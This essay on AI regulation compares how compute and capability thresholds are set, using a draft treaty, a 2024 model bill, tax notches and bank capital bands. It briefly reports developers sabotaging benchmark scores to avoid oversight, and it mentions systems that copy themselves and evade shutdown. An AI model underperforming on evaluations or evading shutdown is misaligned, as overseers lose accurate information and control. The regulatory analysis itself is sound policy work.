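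The training duties also have the same timing problem as a ban on developing superintelligence. A developer could register a training run as tier 2 in good faith but end up with a tier 3 system, for which an authority should have approved a safety plan before training began.

### Compute bands in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, avoids this difficulty by grading training compute. The treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main lines are two compute values:

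| Training compute | Duties |
|---|---|
| below 10^22 FLOP | none |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | report the run in advance, with all code and data; get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; use only approved techniques; accept monitoring and orders to pause |
| above 10^24 FLOP | prohibited |

The treaty would set a lower prohibition line of 10^23 FLOP for further training of finished models, including those that predate the treaty. People could keep using existing models. The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

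Scher and colleagues say that they would rather limit capability, but they settle for compute because a developer can estimate it before training and an inspector can check it. They give practical reasons for each value:

- A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Hobbyists would not cross the line by accident, and models of this size have so far seemed harmless.
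- A run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years on the same chips, so it would be hard to complete with the small clusters that the treaty leaves unmonitored. The line is also slightly below the compute of DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier model of its time that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The 10^23 line exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are available for anyone to download. Governments can't stop people from using them, but they could prevent large modifications.

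These reasons better explain why the lines are convenient than why they are safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that "nobody knows" how high a threshold would be too high. It compares setting one to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. Readers who doubt that there is a cliff will find the limit severe, since a training run at that limit costs only about a million dollars.

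A fixed compute line also allows more capable models over time, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, according to the estimate MIRI cites. If the treaty took two years to come into force, a run of 10^24 FLOP could then produce what takes 9 × 10^24 today, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. This is why the draft also bans research into better training methods. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the compute lines immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change. The veto would protect the treaty against gradual loosening, a danger suggested by Volokh's account of slippery slopes, but it would equally obstruct the gradual tightening that better algorithms may require.

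The middle band is a step between freedom and prohibition only if the inspectors approve some runs. Either country's inspectors may refuse, and the draft does not oblige them to approve any run. If one government refused every run, the ban would in practice start at 10^22 FLOP, one hundredth of the official threshold. A developer that expected refusals, or did not want foreign inspectors to see its data, would have good reason to stay just below 10^22 FLOP.

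The three-part structure is older than MIRI's draft. *Taking control* (2023) proposed to leave development unaffected below a "danger threshold", regulate it above that, and forbid it above a "moratorium threshold", which an international body would update. Some other proposals make an exception to the prohibition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes plans in which a joint international laboratory, but no private company or other developer, could develop models above a second line, set at 10^23 FLOP in one plan and 10^24 in another.

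### Four levels of concern in a 2024 model bill

An American proposal from April 2024 combined compute, test scores and official judgment. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) announced it as model legislation for members of Congress to adopt or adapt. The blogger thezvi went through it clause by clause in *RTFB*.

A system trained with less than 10^24 FLOP was initially classed as low-concern, and its developer had no duties. Above that, the system was medium-concern, and its developer had to register a training plan and test the system every month. If the system reached 80% on any specified benchmark, it became high-concern, and the developer had to report this and stop training. High-concern systems needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights, and deployment.

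The 80% trigger creates a cliff effect. At 79% a developer would continue with monthly tests, and at 80% it would halt an expensive training run and apply for permits. The drafters foresaw that developers might sabotage a benchmark score to attract less scrutiny, and the bill made this a crime. thezvi thought the penalty, six months to a year in prison, was too light. The offence covered a developer who made a capable system fail the test, but apparently not one who stopped training at 79%, which would also avoid the trigger but leave a less capable system.

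The bill did not define the fourth level, "extremely high concern". A new agency would have had 12 months to write a definition and 30 months to set the requirements for deployment. The bill listed what the agency should consider, including whether there was a mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned with human intentions, and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. thezvi saw no way for a system at this level to pass with current methods, and concluded that the level was a formal way to forbid such systems for now. He also pointed out that a system unable to do any of the dangerous things on the list would presumably not belong in the top level.

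One level down, thezvi found a second hidden ban, this time on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The criteria for a deployment permit included plans to trace use, monitor the system and shut it down if necessary, which nobody can do once copies of the model are in circulation. The bill required officials to weigh the benefits of openness and make no automatic determinations, but thezvi thought that a consistent official would have to refuse the permit. On that reading, a company could get a permit at this level only if it kept its weights private.

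Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the whole permit system as an unconstitutional "prior restraint", the American legal term for official censorship before publication. thezvi dismissed this as crying wolf and supported the rising levels of duty, but he thought 10^24 FLOP was too low a threshold for medium concern. He also worried that letting officials consider an applicant's reputation might favour insiders and shut out newcomers. In April 2025, the Center for AI Policy published a successor, the Responsible AI Act, which its *Model Legislation* page describes as focused on testing requirements for advanced systems.

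## One made-up developer under both designs

Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, a developer could have avoided a halt to its training by stopping at 79% on a benchmark instead of 80%. This would pay if the duties above the line cost more than the money the developer would give up by staying below it. Economists have studied the same choice in tax law, and their method can be used to compare one line with several, at least in theory.

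### Notches in tax law

In economics, a *notch* is a point where a small change in what someone does causes a sudden change in the tax they owe. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) describes one in the Saver's Credit, an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 got a credit of 50% on up to $2,000 of savings. At $30,001 the rate fell to 20%, so one extra dollar of income could cost the couple $600.

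Nobody who knows the rules should choose an income just above such a line. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) calculate the width of this range as the jump in tax divided by the share of each extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps. With a tax rate of 20% and a jump of $800, the range is $1,000 wide, because someone who earns $1,000 above the line pays $200 of it in ordinary tax and loses the other $800 to the jump. People avoid an even wider range of incomes, since earning more also takes effort.

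Kleven and Waseem looked for this pattern in Pakistan's income tax records from 2006 to 2008. Moving into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, not only on the part above the line. Incomes bunched just below the lines, and fewer than expected fell just above them.

### When holding back pays

A capability line creates the same kind of notch. Suppose that each point of AGI score adds an amount g to what a developer earns from a system, and that crossing a line at score L brings duties that cost J. A developer that could build a system with score S has two options:

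- cross the line and earn g × S − J
- stop just under the line and earn g × L

Stopping is better when g × (S − L) is less than J, so the developer holds back whenever its score would exceed the line by less than J/g. This is Kleven and Waseem's formula with g in place of the share of each dollar that the taxpayer keeps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point earns a developer $20 million (g) and that the duties cost $300 million in total (J). With a single line at 80, a developer must score J/g, or 15 points, above the line to recover the cost of the duties, so no system ends up with a score between 80 and 95. A developer that could reach 90 would earn only an extra $200 million, so it stops just under 80. A developer that could reach 96 would earn an extra $320 million, so it crosses the line.

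Suppose the legislature splits the same duties into five equal jumps of $60 million, at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Developers who could score up to 3 points above a line now hold back to stay below it. The five ranges still add up to 15 points, so if the scores that developers could reach are evenly spread, the same number hold back as with one line. But they give up an average of 1.5 points instead of 7.5, which reduces the points held back from 15 × 7.5 = 112.5 to 15 × 1.5 = 22.5. In general, splitting the duties into n equal jumps divides the points held back by n, as long as the ranges do not overlap.

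A legislature would probably make the jumps unequal, starting with light duties and leaving the heavy ones for the top. With jumps of $20 million, $20 million, $20 million, $40 million and $200 million, the ranges are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 10 points wide. The points held back total 53.5, and 50 of them come from the last jump, so a scheme with five lines can behave a lot like a scheme with one.

These calculations assume that lowering its score costs a developer nothing beyond the lost earnings. In practice, it would have to measure the system during training, decide what to leave out, and perhaps train a second version. If this costs $50 million each time, holding back pays only when the jump exceeds $50 million plus the lost earnings. With one line, the range of scores over which the developer holds back shrinks to (300 − 50)/20 = 12.5 points. With five equal jumps, it shrinks to half a point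 at each line, or 2.5 points in total. The developer wouldn't hold back for a jump of less than $50 million.

| | One line at 80 | Five equal jumps | Five uneven jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total range of holding back | 15 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| Most that any developer gives up | 15 points | 3 points | 10 points |
| Points held back, summed over evenly spread scores | 112.5 | 22.5 | 53.5 |
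| Total range if managing the score costs $50 million | 12.5 points | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Average cost of duties per developer, with no cost for managing the score | $15 million | $111 million | $61 million |

The last row averages the cost over developers whose highest possible scores range from 0 to 100. Under the single line, only those that could reach 95 or more pay anything. Under five equal jumps, most developers pay something, including many whose systems may be harmless. Someone who thinks duties below 80 achieve nothing could reasonably prefer the single line because it costs developers so much less, even though some hold back under it.

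With five equal jumps, the regulator also knows more about a system whose score is held just under 80, because its developer has already carried out duties costing $240 million.

### What could change the result

The advantage of five lines depends on each band being worth entering. A developer that moves up 10 points earns $200 million and pays $60 million, so it keeps raising its score. If each point earned only $5 million, the same move would earn $50 million and still cost $60 million. Every developer that couldn't reach 100 would then stop just under 40, whereas the single line would let them all go up to 80. Bands can therefore discourage capability more than one high line if the duties in the lower bands cost more than the extra capability earns.

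Points are also unlikely to all be worth the same. A developer that can choose how far to improve its system will continue until the next point earns about what it costs to build, so the last few points add little profit. Suppose the lost profit grows with the square of the distance, so that stopping one point short costs $1 million and stopping ten points short costs $100 million. The single line then has a range of about 17 points, and the five equal lines have ranges of nearly 8 points each, or 39 in total. The points held back come to 150 under both designs, so the fivefold drop disappears, although five lines still cut the lost profit by more than half. The result in the table is therefore less secure than it looks, because it depends on every point having the same value.

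The US Gas Guzzler Tax, a real tax with many small steps, gives another reason for doubt. The tax rises as a car's fuel economy falls, and an improvement of a tenth of a mile per gallon can move a car to a lower step, which saves about $800 on average. Slemrod and his colleague James Sallee found that cars bunch on the low-tax side of the steps. They calculated that these steps rewarded better fuel economy at an average rate of $4,720 per mile per gallon, when the benefit to society justified only $800. The changes carmakers made to reach a lower step cost them more than the changes were worth to society. Small steps did not prevent this waste because carmakers could adjust fuel economy precisely and many models were near a step.

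An AI developer probably has less control over its score. Training does not stop at exactly 79.9, and graders can disagree by a point or more, so a cautious developer would aim lower, perhaps at 77. Giving up those three extra points would cost it $60 million, which would make holding back pointless under the five equal jumps and reduce the single line's range to 12 points. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues model a similar problem using tax records from small businesses in South Africa. When people can choose only among a few options, they do not bunch exactly at a line, and some end up just above it.

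Many people also fail to respond to notches at all. In Kleven and Waseem's data, about 90% of the wage earners in the region just above a line, where nobody should want to be, stayed there, as did 50 to 80% of the self-employed. Inexperience seems to explain part of this, because people who had filed taxes before were less likely to make the mistake. A frontier AI company has lawyers and only a few systems to watch, so it would probably respond more than a Pakistani wage earner. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, a study of labour supply, measures such frictions by the loss people will tolerate before they adjust. By that measure, a company would find a jump of $300 million hard to ignore but might not bother to avoid one of $20 million.

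Competition could lead a company to cross the line or to stay below it. If customers move to the best system on the market, a company that falls three points behind a rival may lose far more than $60 million, in which case it will cross the line. But if every company stops just under 80, nobody falls behind. A single line that stands out, like Schelling's meeting place at Grand Central Station, could help companies do this without an agreement.

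The spread of scores matters too. The example assumes that systems are equally likely to score anywhere on the scale. If most score between 50 and 70, a single line at 80 doesn't yet lead developers to hold back, while three of the five lower-priced jumps fall where most systems score.

Developers may also redesign a product instead of weakening it. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers responded with a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. Chip makers have designed products to fit just under export limits. Slemrod passes on a story from Jerusalem, where the property tax per square metre was higher for flats over 120 square metres. Some buyers were said to purchase two smaller adjacent flats and knock down the wall between them. An AI developer could similarly sell two models that each score under 80 but work together as one system, so a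 law would have to define what counts as a system.

Weak testing can also lower a score without making the system less capable or profitable, in which case J/g understates the incentive to hold back.

### Smooth duties and their limits

If five small jumps are better than one large one, a scheme with no jumps might be better still. The cost could rise steadily by $6 million a point between 40 and 90, until it reached the full $300 million. The developer would still keep $14 million from each point, so with a constant g it would have no reason to hold back. Legislatures can write rules like this. Since 2004, parts of the German income tax have had a rate that rises continuously with income, and taxpayers seem able to comply.

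The law professor Adam Kolber makes the general case for such rules in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016). He compares a smooth law to a dimmer and a bumpy one to an ordinary light switch. A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy, because a driver pays the same for going one mile per hour over the limit as for going forty over. A fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother. He argues that, under leading theories of punishment, penalties should grow gradually with blame or danger, and that bumpy laws have to round the right penalty to the nearest one available.

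Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, adds that officials often have little idea where a line should go. Under a smooth law, a slightly misplaced line causes only a slightly wrong result. He also gives an example of successful smoothing. Many American jurisdictions used to deny all compensation to accident victims who were even a little at fault. Most now reduce the payment in proportion to the victim's share of the fault, though some still have a cut-off.

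This argument fits the AGI score well, since nobody knows whether 80 is the right place for a line. But smoothing makes mistaken charges smaller and more common. Suppose a grader gives every system one point too many. With a single line, only the developer of a system that just misses 80 is overcharged, by $300 million. With five equal lines, developers just below any of the five are overcharged by $60 million each. With the smooth schedule, every developer between 40 and 90 pays an extra $6 million. If scores are evenly spread, the total overcharge is the same in all three cases. Smoothing protects any one company from a ruinous mistake, but it gives many more companies a reason to complain. Slemrod notes that exam marks out of 100 similarly give every student a reason to argue for another mark, while letter grades give a reason only to students near a boundary, who argue harder.

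The Pakistani data support smoothing more directly. In 2008 the government let wage earners choose a second tax schedule, in which the total tax never jumped and only the rate on additional income changed at certain points. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and Kleven and Waseem found no statistically significant bunching at the new points. These taxpayers had responded only weakly to the old notches, so the result does not show that AI companies would ignore a smooth schedule.

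There may be limits to how much of the duty a legislature can smooth. Eisenberg (2021), in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, accepts that smooth punishments are a good aim and examines what stands in the way. Courts can adjust a fine by a dollar or a sentence by a day. Shorter sentences, open prisons and home confinement fill some of the gap between prison and freedom, but a sharp difference remains between being locked up and not. Her evidence includes a Rhode Island programme that lets eligible people serve twice the time at home with electronic monitoring instead of going to prison. Everyone eligible has chosen this since the programme began in 1989, which suggests that prison is a much worse punishment than its length alone indicates.

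For AI developers, divisible duties such as fees and hours of testing correspond to the fine, and a licence corresponds to prison. The uneven jumps in the example could represent a mix of the two, with $100 million of testing and reporting spread over the lower four lines and a licence costing $200 million required at the line at 80. If the regulator smoothed the first $100 million completely, the points held back would fall only from 53.5 to 50.

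To do better, the regulator would have to make the licence cheaper or more gradual. For example, it could let a developer serve 10,000 users at first and raise the number as evidence of safety comes in, or make the review a week longer for each point above the line. Either change would turn part of the licence into a divisible duty. But the regulator would still need the power to refuse, and a developer that expects a refusal would still face a jump equal to everything the system would have earned.

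A ban at 80 would deter every developer from crossing it, however far above 80 its system could score, because crossing would cost the developer all its earnings from the system, not just $300 million. Allowing a banned system to run for part of each day would be absurd if the danger is that it might escape control. In this case, holding points back is the purpose of the rule, so those points should not be counted as waste.

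Eisenberg raises two further obstacles that apply to AI. One is stigma, which tends to be all-or-nothing. A criminal record can keep someone out of a job long after a short sentence has ended. An official label such as "high-risk system" might likewise deter hospitals or insurers even if it carries only light duties. The jump would then be larger than the legislature intended, and cutting hours of testing would not reduce it.

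The other obstacle is that people can dispute what the law measures. Her example is reasonableness in self-defence, which depends on whose point of view a court adopts. A smooth schedule based on the AGI score would have the same problem, because the specialist and the all-rounder, each scoring 60%, would still pay the same amount. Kolber agrees that choosing the right measure comes before deciding how smooth the law should be.

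Kolber also accepts that a sharp line can be better when people need to apply a rule quickly. American police can arrest someone in public for a felony without a warrant, and the line between felonies and lesser crimes is crude but easy to use. A start-up needs to know whether it has any duties without hiring a team of graders. That is a good argument for a clear lowest line, but a weaker one for attaching $300 million of duties to it.

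Kolber's case seems right for testing, fees and reports, where a regulator can easily avoid large jumps. The obstacles Eisenberg describes matter most at the top of the scale, where licences and bans apply. Even there, a jump may be justified if the danger rises suddenly, for example when a system first becomes able to copy itself and evade shutdown. The law would then have to test for that ability directly.

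### Narrow bands and fast progress

Splitting duties into more bands makes each band narrower, and AI systems may pass through narrow bands quickly. AGI scores rose from 27% for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 57% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. At that rate of 30 points in 29 months, a 10-point band would last about ten months. Ten bands of 5 points would halve the points held back in the example, from 22.5 to 11.25, but each would last only about five months.

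Two models are weak evidence of a trend. Progress could slow near the top of the scale, where the remaining points include long-term memory, or speed up if someone solves that problem. But a regulator could easily take longer than ten months to write the rules for a band. At the pace from GPT-4 to GPT-5, systems would climb through three 10-point bands in the 30 months that the 2024 model bill allowed for its top level.

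A single release can also skip a band. A company that released only GPT-4 and GPT-5 would go from below the lowest line, at 40, to the band between 50 and 60, skipping the band where officials were supposed to practise on lighter duties. If the duties are cumulative, the company would have to meet those of both bands at once. The regulator could ask for a forecast of the score before training to give both sides time to prepare, although a forecast can be wrong by more than the width of a band.

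Holding back makes large leaps more likely. Suppose a developer could improve its system by about a point a month. Under the single line, it would stay just under 80 for about 15 months and then release a system that scores 95, so the first system to face any duties would be far more capable than one at the line. With five equal jumps, the developer would wait about three months at each line and then move 3 points past it. If the regulator could write and apply the rules fast enough to keep up, it would see a system at about 43, another at about 53, and so on.

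## Score bands in bank regulation and what banks did near the lines

Bank regulators adopted a composite score with bands in the early 2010s, and the duties attached to it began to apply in 2016. Like frontier AI companies, the banks involved are few, large and well advised, so their behaviour near the lines is probably a better guide to how AI developers would respond than the tax returns of Pakistani wage earners.

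The scheme applies to *global systemically important banks* (G-SIBs), banks whose failure could damage the financial system worldwide. In the crisis of 2007 to 2009, governments supported several large banks because they feared the effects of letting them fail. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, later decided that such banks should have extra capital. Capital is money from a bank's shareholders, not from lenders or depositors. It absorbs losses, so a bank with more of it is less likely to fail.

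### Five categories and 100-point bands

The score has five categories, each with a weight of 20%:

- size
- interconnectedness, which is mainly how much the bank owes to other financial firms and how much they owe to it
- substitutability, or how hard it would be for other banks to take over services such as payments
- complexity, which covers derivatives and assets that are hard to value
- activity across borders

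Each category contains between one and four indicators. For each indicator, a bank works out its share of the total for about 75 of the world's largest banks, then multiplies by the indicator's weight and by 10,000:

points = (bank's amount / total for all the banks) × weight × 10,000

One indicator is the amount of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. It has a weight of 6.67%, so a bank with 5% of the total gets 0.05 × 0.0667 × 10,000, or about 33 points. A bank whose points add up to 130 or more is a G-SIB.

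The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, uses this international score and a second one of its own. *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), the Federal Reserve's proposal to revise the American rules, calls them method 1 and method 2. Method 2 replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding. This is money that a bank borrows for short periods, mostly from financial firms and other large lenders, who may all want it back in a crisis. Method 2 also multiplies the bank's dollar amounts by fixed numbers, so the growth of other banks doesn't affect its score.

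An American G-SIB calculates both scores and owes the higher of the two surcharges:

| Score | Surcharge under method 1 (international) | Surcharge under method 2 (American) |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| each further 100 points | 1.0 percentage point more | 0.5 percentage points more |

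For all eight American G-SIBs the method 2 surcharge is currently the higher one, and on average it is about twice the other.

The surcharge is a percentage of *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier assets count for more. A bank with a total of $1 trillion and a method 2 score of 329 must have $15 billion of extra capital. At a score of 330, it must have $20 billion. If the bank's score grows by 5% a year, it goes from 329 to 330 in about three weeks.

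The bank can lend or invest the additional $5 billion, but it still bears a cost because shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders do. If the difference were 5 percentage points (an invented figure), the jump would cost the bank $250 million a year. A bank that falls short of its requirement faces limits on bonuses and on payments to shareholders.

The Federal Reserve sets higher surcharges for banks with higher scores to make the expected damage from each bank more equal. If one bank's failure would do twice as much harm as another's, the first should have enough capital to make its failure about half as likely. AI regulators can't do this calculation yet, because nobody knows how much less likely an accident becomes after another hundred hours of testing.

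Like the AGI score, the bank score hides differences in profile and limits how much one category can add. Points for substitutability stop at 100, so a bank at that limit can take on more payments business without raising its method 1 score in that category.

### Shrinking for one day a year

Most of the indicators are measured on the last day of the bank's financial year, so a bank can shrink in late December and grow back in January. Regulators call this *window-dressing*. Unlike the developer in the made-up example, who gave up capability for good, a bank that window-dresses lowers its score but remains just as important to the financial system for the rest of the year.

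The best evidence comes from *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), which uses confidential quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. These banks accounted for about 97% of the world's derivatives traded outside exchanges. The researchers measured how far each bank's derivatives fell at year-end compared with the quarters before and after.

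Banks have reasons to shrink in December that are unrelated to their scores. Their clients may trade less over the holidays, and banks cancel contracts that offset each other to reduce their risks. Some taxes on banks and several other regulations also use year-end figures. To isolate the effect of the score, Naylor and colleagues divided the banks by their distance from a line. Fifteen banks spent at least half of the period no more than 40 points below a line. The other 55 were usually further away or above a line, so they had less to gain from losing a few points. Holidays and taxes should affect both groups.

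Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Once the capital requirement took effect, the 55 carried on as before, but the cuts by the 15 grew to more than 20% in 2019 and were still nearly 15% in the following two years. After allowing for size, type of business, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues attribute 8 percentage points of the cuts to the G-SIB rules. The 15 banks had €351 trillion of derivatives in 2022, and 8% of that is €28 trillion, which they round to €30 trillion. This is about 5% of the world total and around half of the year-end fall.

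These sums look large because they are *notional* amounts. A contract to swap interest payments on €100 million counts as €100 million, although the two sides exchange only the interest. On average, each of the 15 banks had a little under 4% of the world's derivatives, worth about 25 points, so cutting its derivatives by 20% would lower its score by only about 5 points. A bank in the middle of a band would rarely bother, but 5 points are enough to move a bank that expects to finish just above a line into the band below.

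The exact figure is open to doubt. Naylor and colleagues' formula adds together the fall from the autumn quarter and the rise into the spring quarter, then divides by the average of those two quarters. As printed, this counts a 4% fall as 8%, and correcting it would reduce the €28 trillion to €14 trillion. However, they also tried three measures that count a fall only once, and these gave effects of 6 to 8 percentage points, or €21 trillion to €28 trillion. The yearly results are statistically significant only for 2017 to 2019. By 2021 only seven banks were just below a line, down from 16 in 2017, so the later estimates include many banks with little reason to window-dress.

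The effect also depends on what counts as close to a line. It holds for banks up to 30 or 40 points below a line, but is no longer significant when the group is all banks within 25 points on either side. This makes sense if banks just above a line expect no benefit from shrinking. Supervisors can use their judgement to move a bank up a band, and the Basel Committee sets stricter criteria for moving one down, so a bank that dipped below the line might expect its supervisor to move it back up. An AI regulator with a similar power could discourage developers from lowering a score at the last minute, but developers would find it harder to predict their duties.

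*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025), a study for the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, followed large international banks over eight years. G-SIBs cut the amounts that enter the score about twice as much at year-end as other banks did, and they reversed the cuts early the next year. This comparison is weaker evidence on its own, because G-SIBs differ from other banks in many ways. But the study also found that the cuts were largest among G-SIBs that were close to a line or already had a high surcharge. Pliszka and Schlam report larger cuts both for banks near a higher requirement and for banks near a lower one, so they don't entirely agree with Naylor and colleagues about banks just above a line.

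Garcia, Lewrick and Secnik (2021) estimated how often the year-end dip changes a bank's duties by comparing the official scores of banks in the European Union with the scores they would have had at other times of year. According to a later version of the paper, cited by Naylor and colleagues, the dip gave up to 13 banks lower requirements between 2014 and 2020, and three of them avoided becoming G-SIBs. The estimate doesn't show that the banks lowered their scores deliberately, since an ordinary seasonal dip would have the same effect. Either way, the banks had less capital than their activity during the rest of the year warranted.

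Window-dressing can also harm other people. Banks that suddenly do less business leave some clients unable to trade, and prices can swing more as a result. For example, Naylor and colleagues cite a study of *repos*, which are short-term loans with securities as collateral. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs near a line in that study cut the repos that counted towards their scores but kept up those that did not. The study covered only six G-SIBs, and in Naylor and colleagues' own, larger sample, the link between the rules and repos was only marginally significant.

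There is less evidence of lasting change. The Federal Reserve cites a study that found higher surcharges led G-SIBs to lend less to American companies. Lending less is closer to building a weaker AI system, although the surcharge raises the cost of lending throughout a band, not only near a line.

### Smaller steps in the March 2026 proposal

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve reported that method 2 scores tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at year-end. It did not say how many scores did so, and with only eight banks the pattern could partly be chance, but it is consistent with banks avoiding the next line. The Federal Reserve proposed dividing each 100-point method 2 band into five, so that a bank's surcharge would rise by 0.1 percentage points every 20 points instead of by 0.5 every 100.

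For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the bands give these amounts of extra capital:

| Method 2 score | Current bands | Proposed bands |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | $15 billion | $13 billion |
| 280 | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| 329 | $15 billion | $17 billion |
| 330 | $20 billion | $18 billion |
| 429 | $20 billion | $22 billion |

The jump from 329 to 330 would shrink from $5 billion to $1 billion. A bank that stays just under the line today, at 329, would need $2 billion more than it does now, and would have to lower its score to 289 to get back to $15 billion. (The notice gives a surcharge of 2.5% for a score of 280, which appears to be a mistake, since both sets of bands give 1.5%.)

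In 2015 the Federal Reserve chose wide bands so that small changes at a bank would usually not affect its surcharge. With narrow bands, surcharges change more often. A bank with a score of 300 that grows by 5% gains 15 points, which would take it over a line from most starting points within a 20-point band. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to find planning easier, because each change will be small.

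Narrow bands wouldn't stop window-dressing by themselves. Suppose the bank in the table can remove 8 points from its score each December. With 100-point bands, this lowers its surcharge only if its score would otherwise be one of the 8 just above a line, in which case the bank saves $5 billion of capital. With 20-point bands, it works for 8 scores out of every 20 but saves only $1 billion. Averaged over all possible scores, the saving is $400 million in both cases. More banks would have a reason to window-dress, but each would gain less. Most would stop if the cuts lost them a lot of business, but a bank that can cancel contracts cheaply might do it every year.

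### Averaging and indexing

The proposal would therefore address the problem more directly by having G-SIBs report yearly averages for the indicators they now report as of a single day. They would average daily figures for derivatives and other items that a bank can easily adjust for one date, and monthly figures where daily reporting would be costly or add little. A bank that cut its derivatives by 20% for the last week of December would reduce its yearly average by only about 0.4%. To lower its score substantially, it would have to do less business for much of the year, which is what the surcharge is supposed to encourage.

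The Federal Reserve estimates that averaging would raise method 2 scores by about 2% and method 1 scores by 2 to 3%. For a bank with a score of 400, 2% is 8 points. These estimates suggest that year-end dips, deliberate or not, lower most scores only modestly, but even a small dip can move a bank near a line into a lower band.

Another problem is that method 2 scores rise with inflation and economic growth. The fixed numbers in the formula date from 2015, so a bank whose business grows by 5% a year in dollars also gains 5% a year in points. Starting from 300, it would pass 330 within two years and need more capital, even if the economy grew just as fast and the bank became no more important relative to it. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their method 1 scores, which measure their share of the world total, fell by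 3%.

The proposal would divide most of the fixed numbers in method 2 by 1.2 to undo this drift. The Federal Reserve would then lower the numbers each year in line with the three-year average growth of the American economy in current dollars. A bank that grew at the same rate as the economy would keep its score. If that average were negative, the numbers would not change, because raising them would increase capital requirements in a slump, when banks are least able to meet them.

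The proposal also corrects two mistakes in how method 2 treats short-term wholesale funding. The current formula divides this funding by the bank's risk-weighted assets, then multiplies by 350. A bank with $200 billion of it and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets gets 70 points. If the bank adds $100 billion of risk-weighted assets without increasing this funding, it gets only about 64, so taking on more risky assets lowers this part of its score. The Federal Reserve would drop the division. It would also reduce the category's weight, which has been about 30% of the total since the rules began instead of the intended 20%. The weighting mistake has lasted more than ten years, even though the regulator has the data and supervises only eight such banks, so the designer of an AI score should expect to get some weights wrong and make them easy to correct.

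Altogether, the proposal would cut surcharges by an estimated 0.4 percentage points on average, and the capital they require by $23 billion, or 10%. The reduction comes from the changes to the formula. Narrower bands have no effect on average, because they raise the surcharge for some banks and lower it for others, and the other changes move scores away from where they cluster now. Someone who thinks banks need more capital could therefore support the narrow bands but oppose the rest of the proposal. The size of the reduction also depends heavily on the choice of index. It would be about 18% if the Federal Reserve adjusted method 2 for consumer prices since 2015 instead of dividing by 1.2, and only 2.4% if it updated the world totals behind the formula.

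### Grace periods and the remaining cliffs

A bank that moves up a band gets an extra year before it needs the additional capital, while a reduction applies sooner. For example, a higher surcharge calculated from data for the end of 2026 would take effect on January 1, 2029. If data for the end of 2027 produced a lower surcharge, that one would apply on the same date instead. The proposal would clarify the wording of these rules without changing them.

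In effect, a bank must meet only the lower of its last two calculated surcharges. This gives it time to raise capital or shrink, but in theory a bank could also window-dress every second year and keep the lower surcharge permanently. Averaging over the year would make this harder, because the bank would have to keep its activity down for much of every second year.

The proposal would leave some cliffs, the largest of them at the entry line. An American bank that goes from 129 to 130 on method 1 becomes a G-SIB and needs extra capital of at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets. That 1% is ten times the new step in method 2. The averaging rules are also weaker at this line, because a bank that isn't yet a G-SIB would only have to average its figures from the four quarter-ends. It could still try to stay below the line by shrinking on four days a year instead of one.

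Method 1 would keep its 100-point bands, because the Federal Reserve wants to stay consistent with the international standard. These bands have little effect today because method 2 produces the higher surcharge for every American G-SIB. But under the proposal, method 1 would produce the higher surcharge for two of the eight, and crossing the next line on method 1 could still raise their surcharges by half a percentage point or more, however smooth method 2 becomes.

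The current bands still apply in October 2026. The Federal Reserve took comments on its proposed changes until June 18, and they would take effect two calendar quarters after it adopts a final rule, so even a rule adopted the day after comments closed would not be in force yet. The Federal Reserve is also withdrawing a 2023 proposal to revise the G-SIB rules.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

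The banks' experience is more relevant to how firms respond to a line than to how a regulator can fix the problem. A capital requirement, unlike a licence, can be divided, so the Federal Reserve can replace one $5 billion step with five $1 billion steps.

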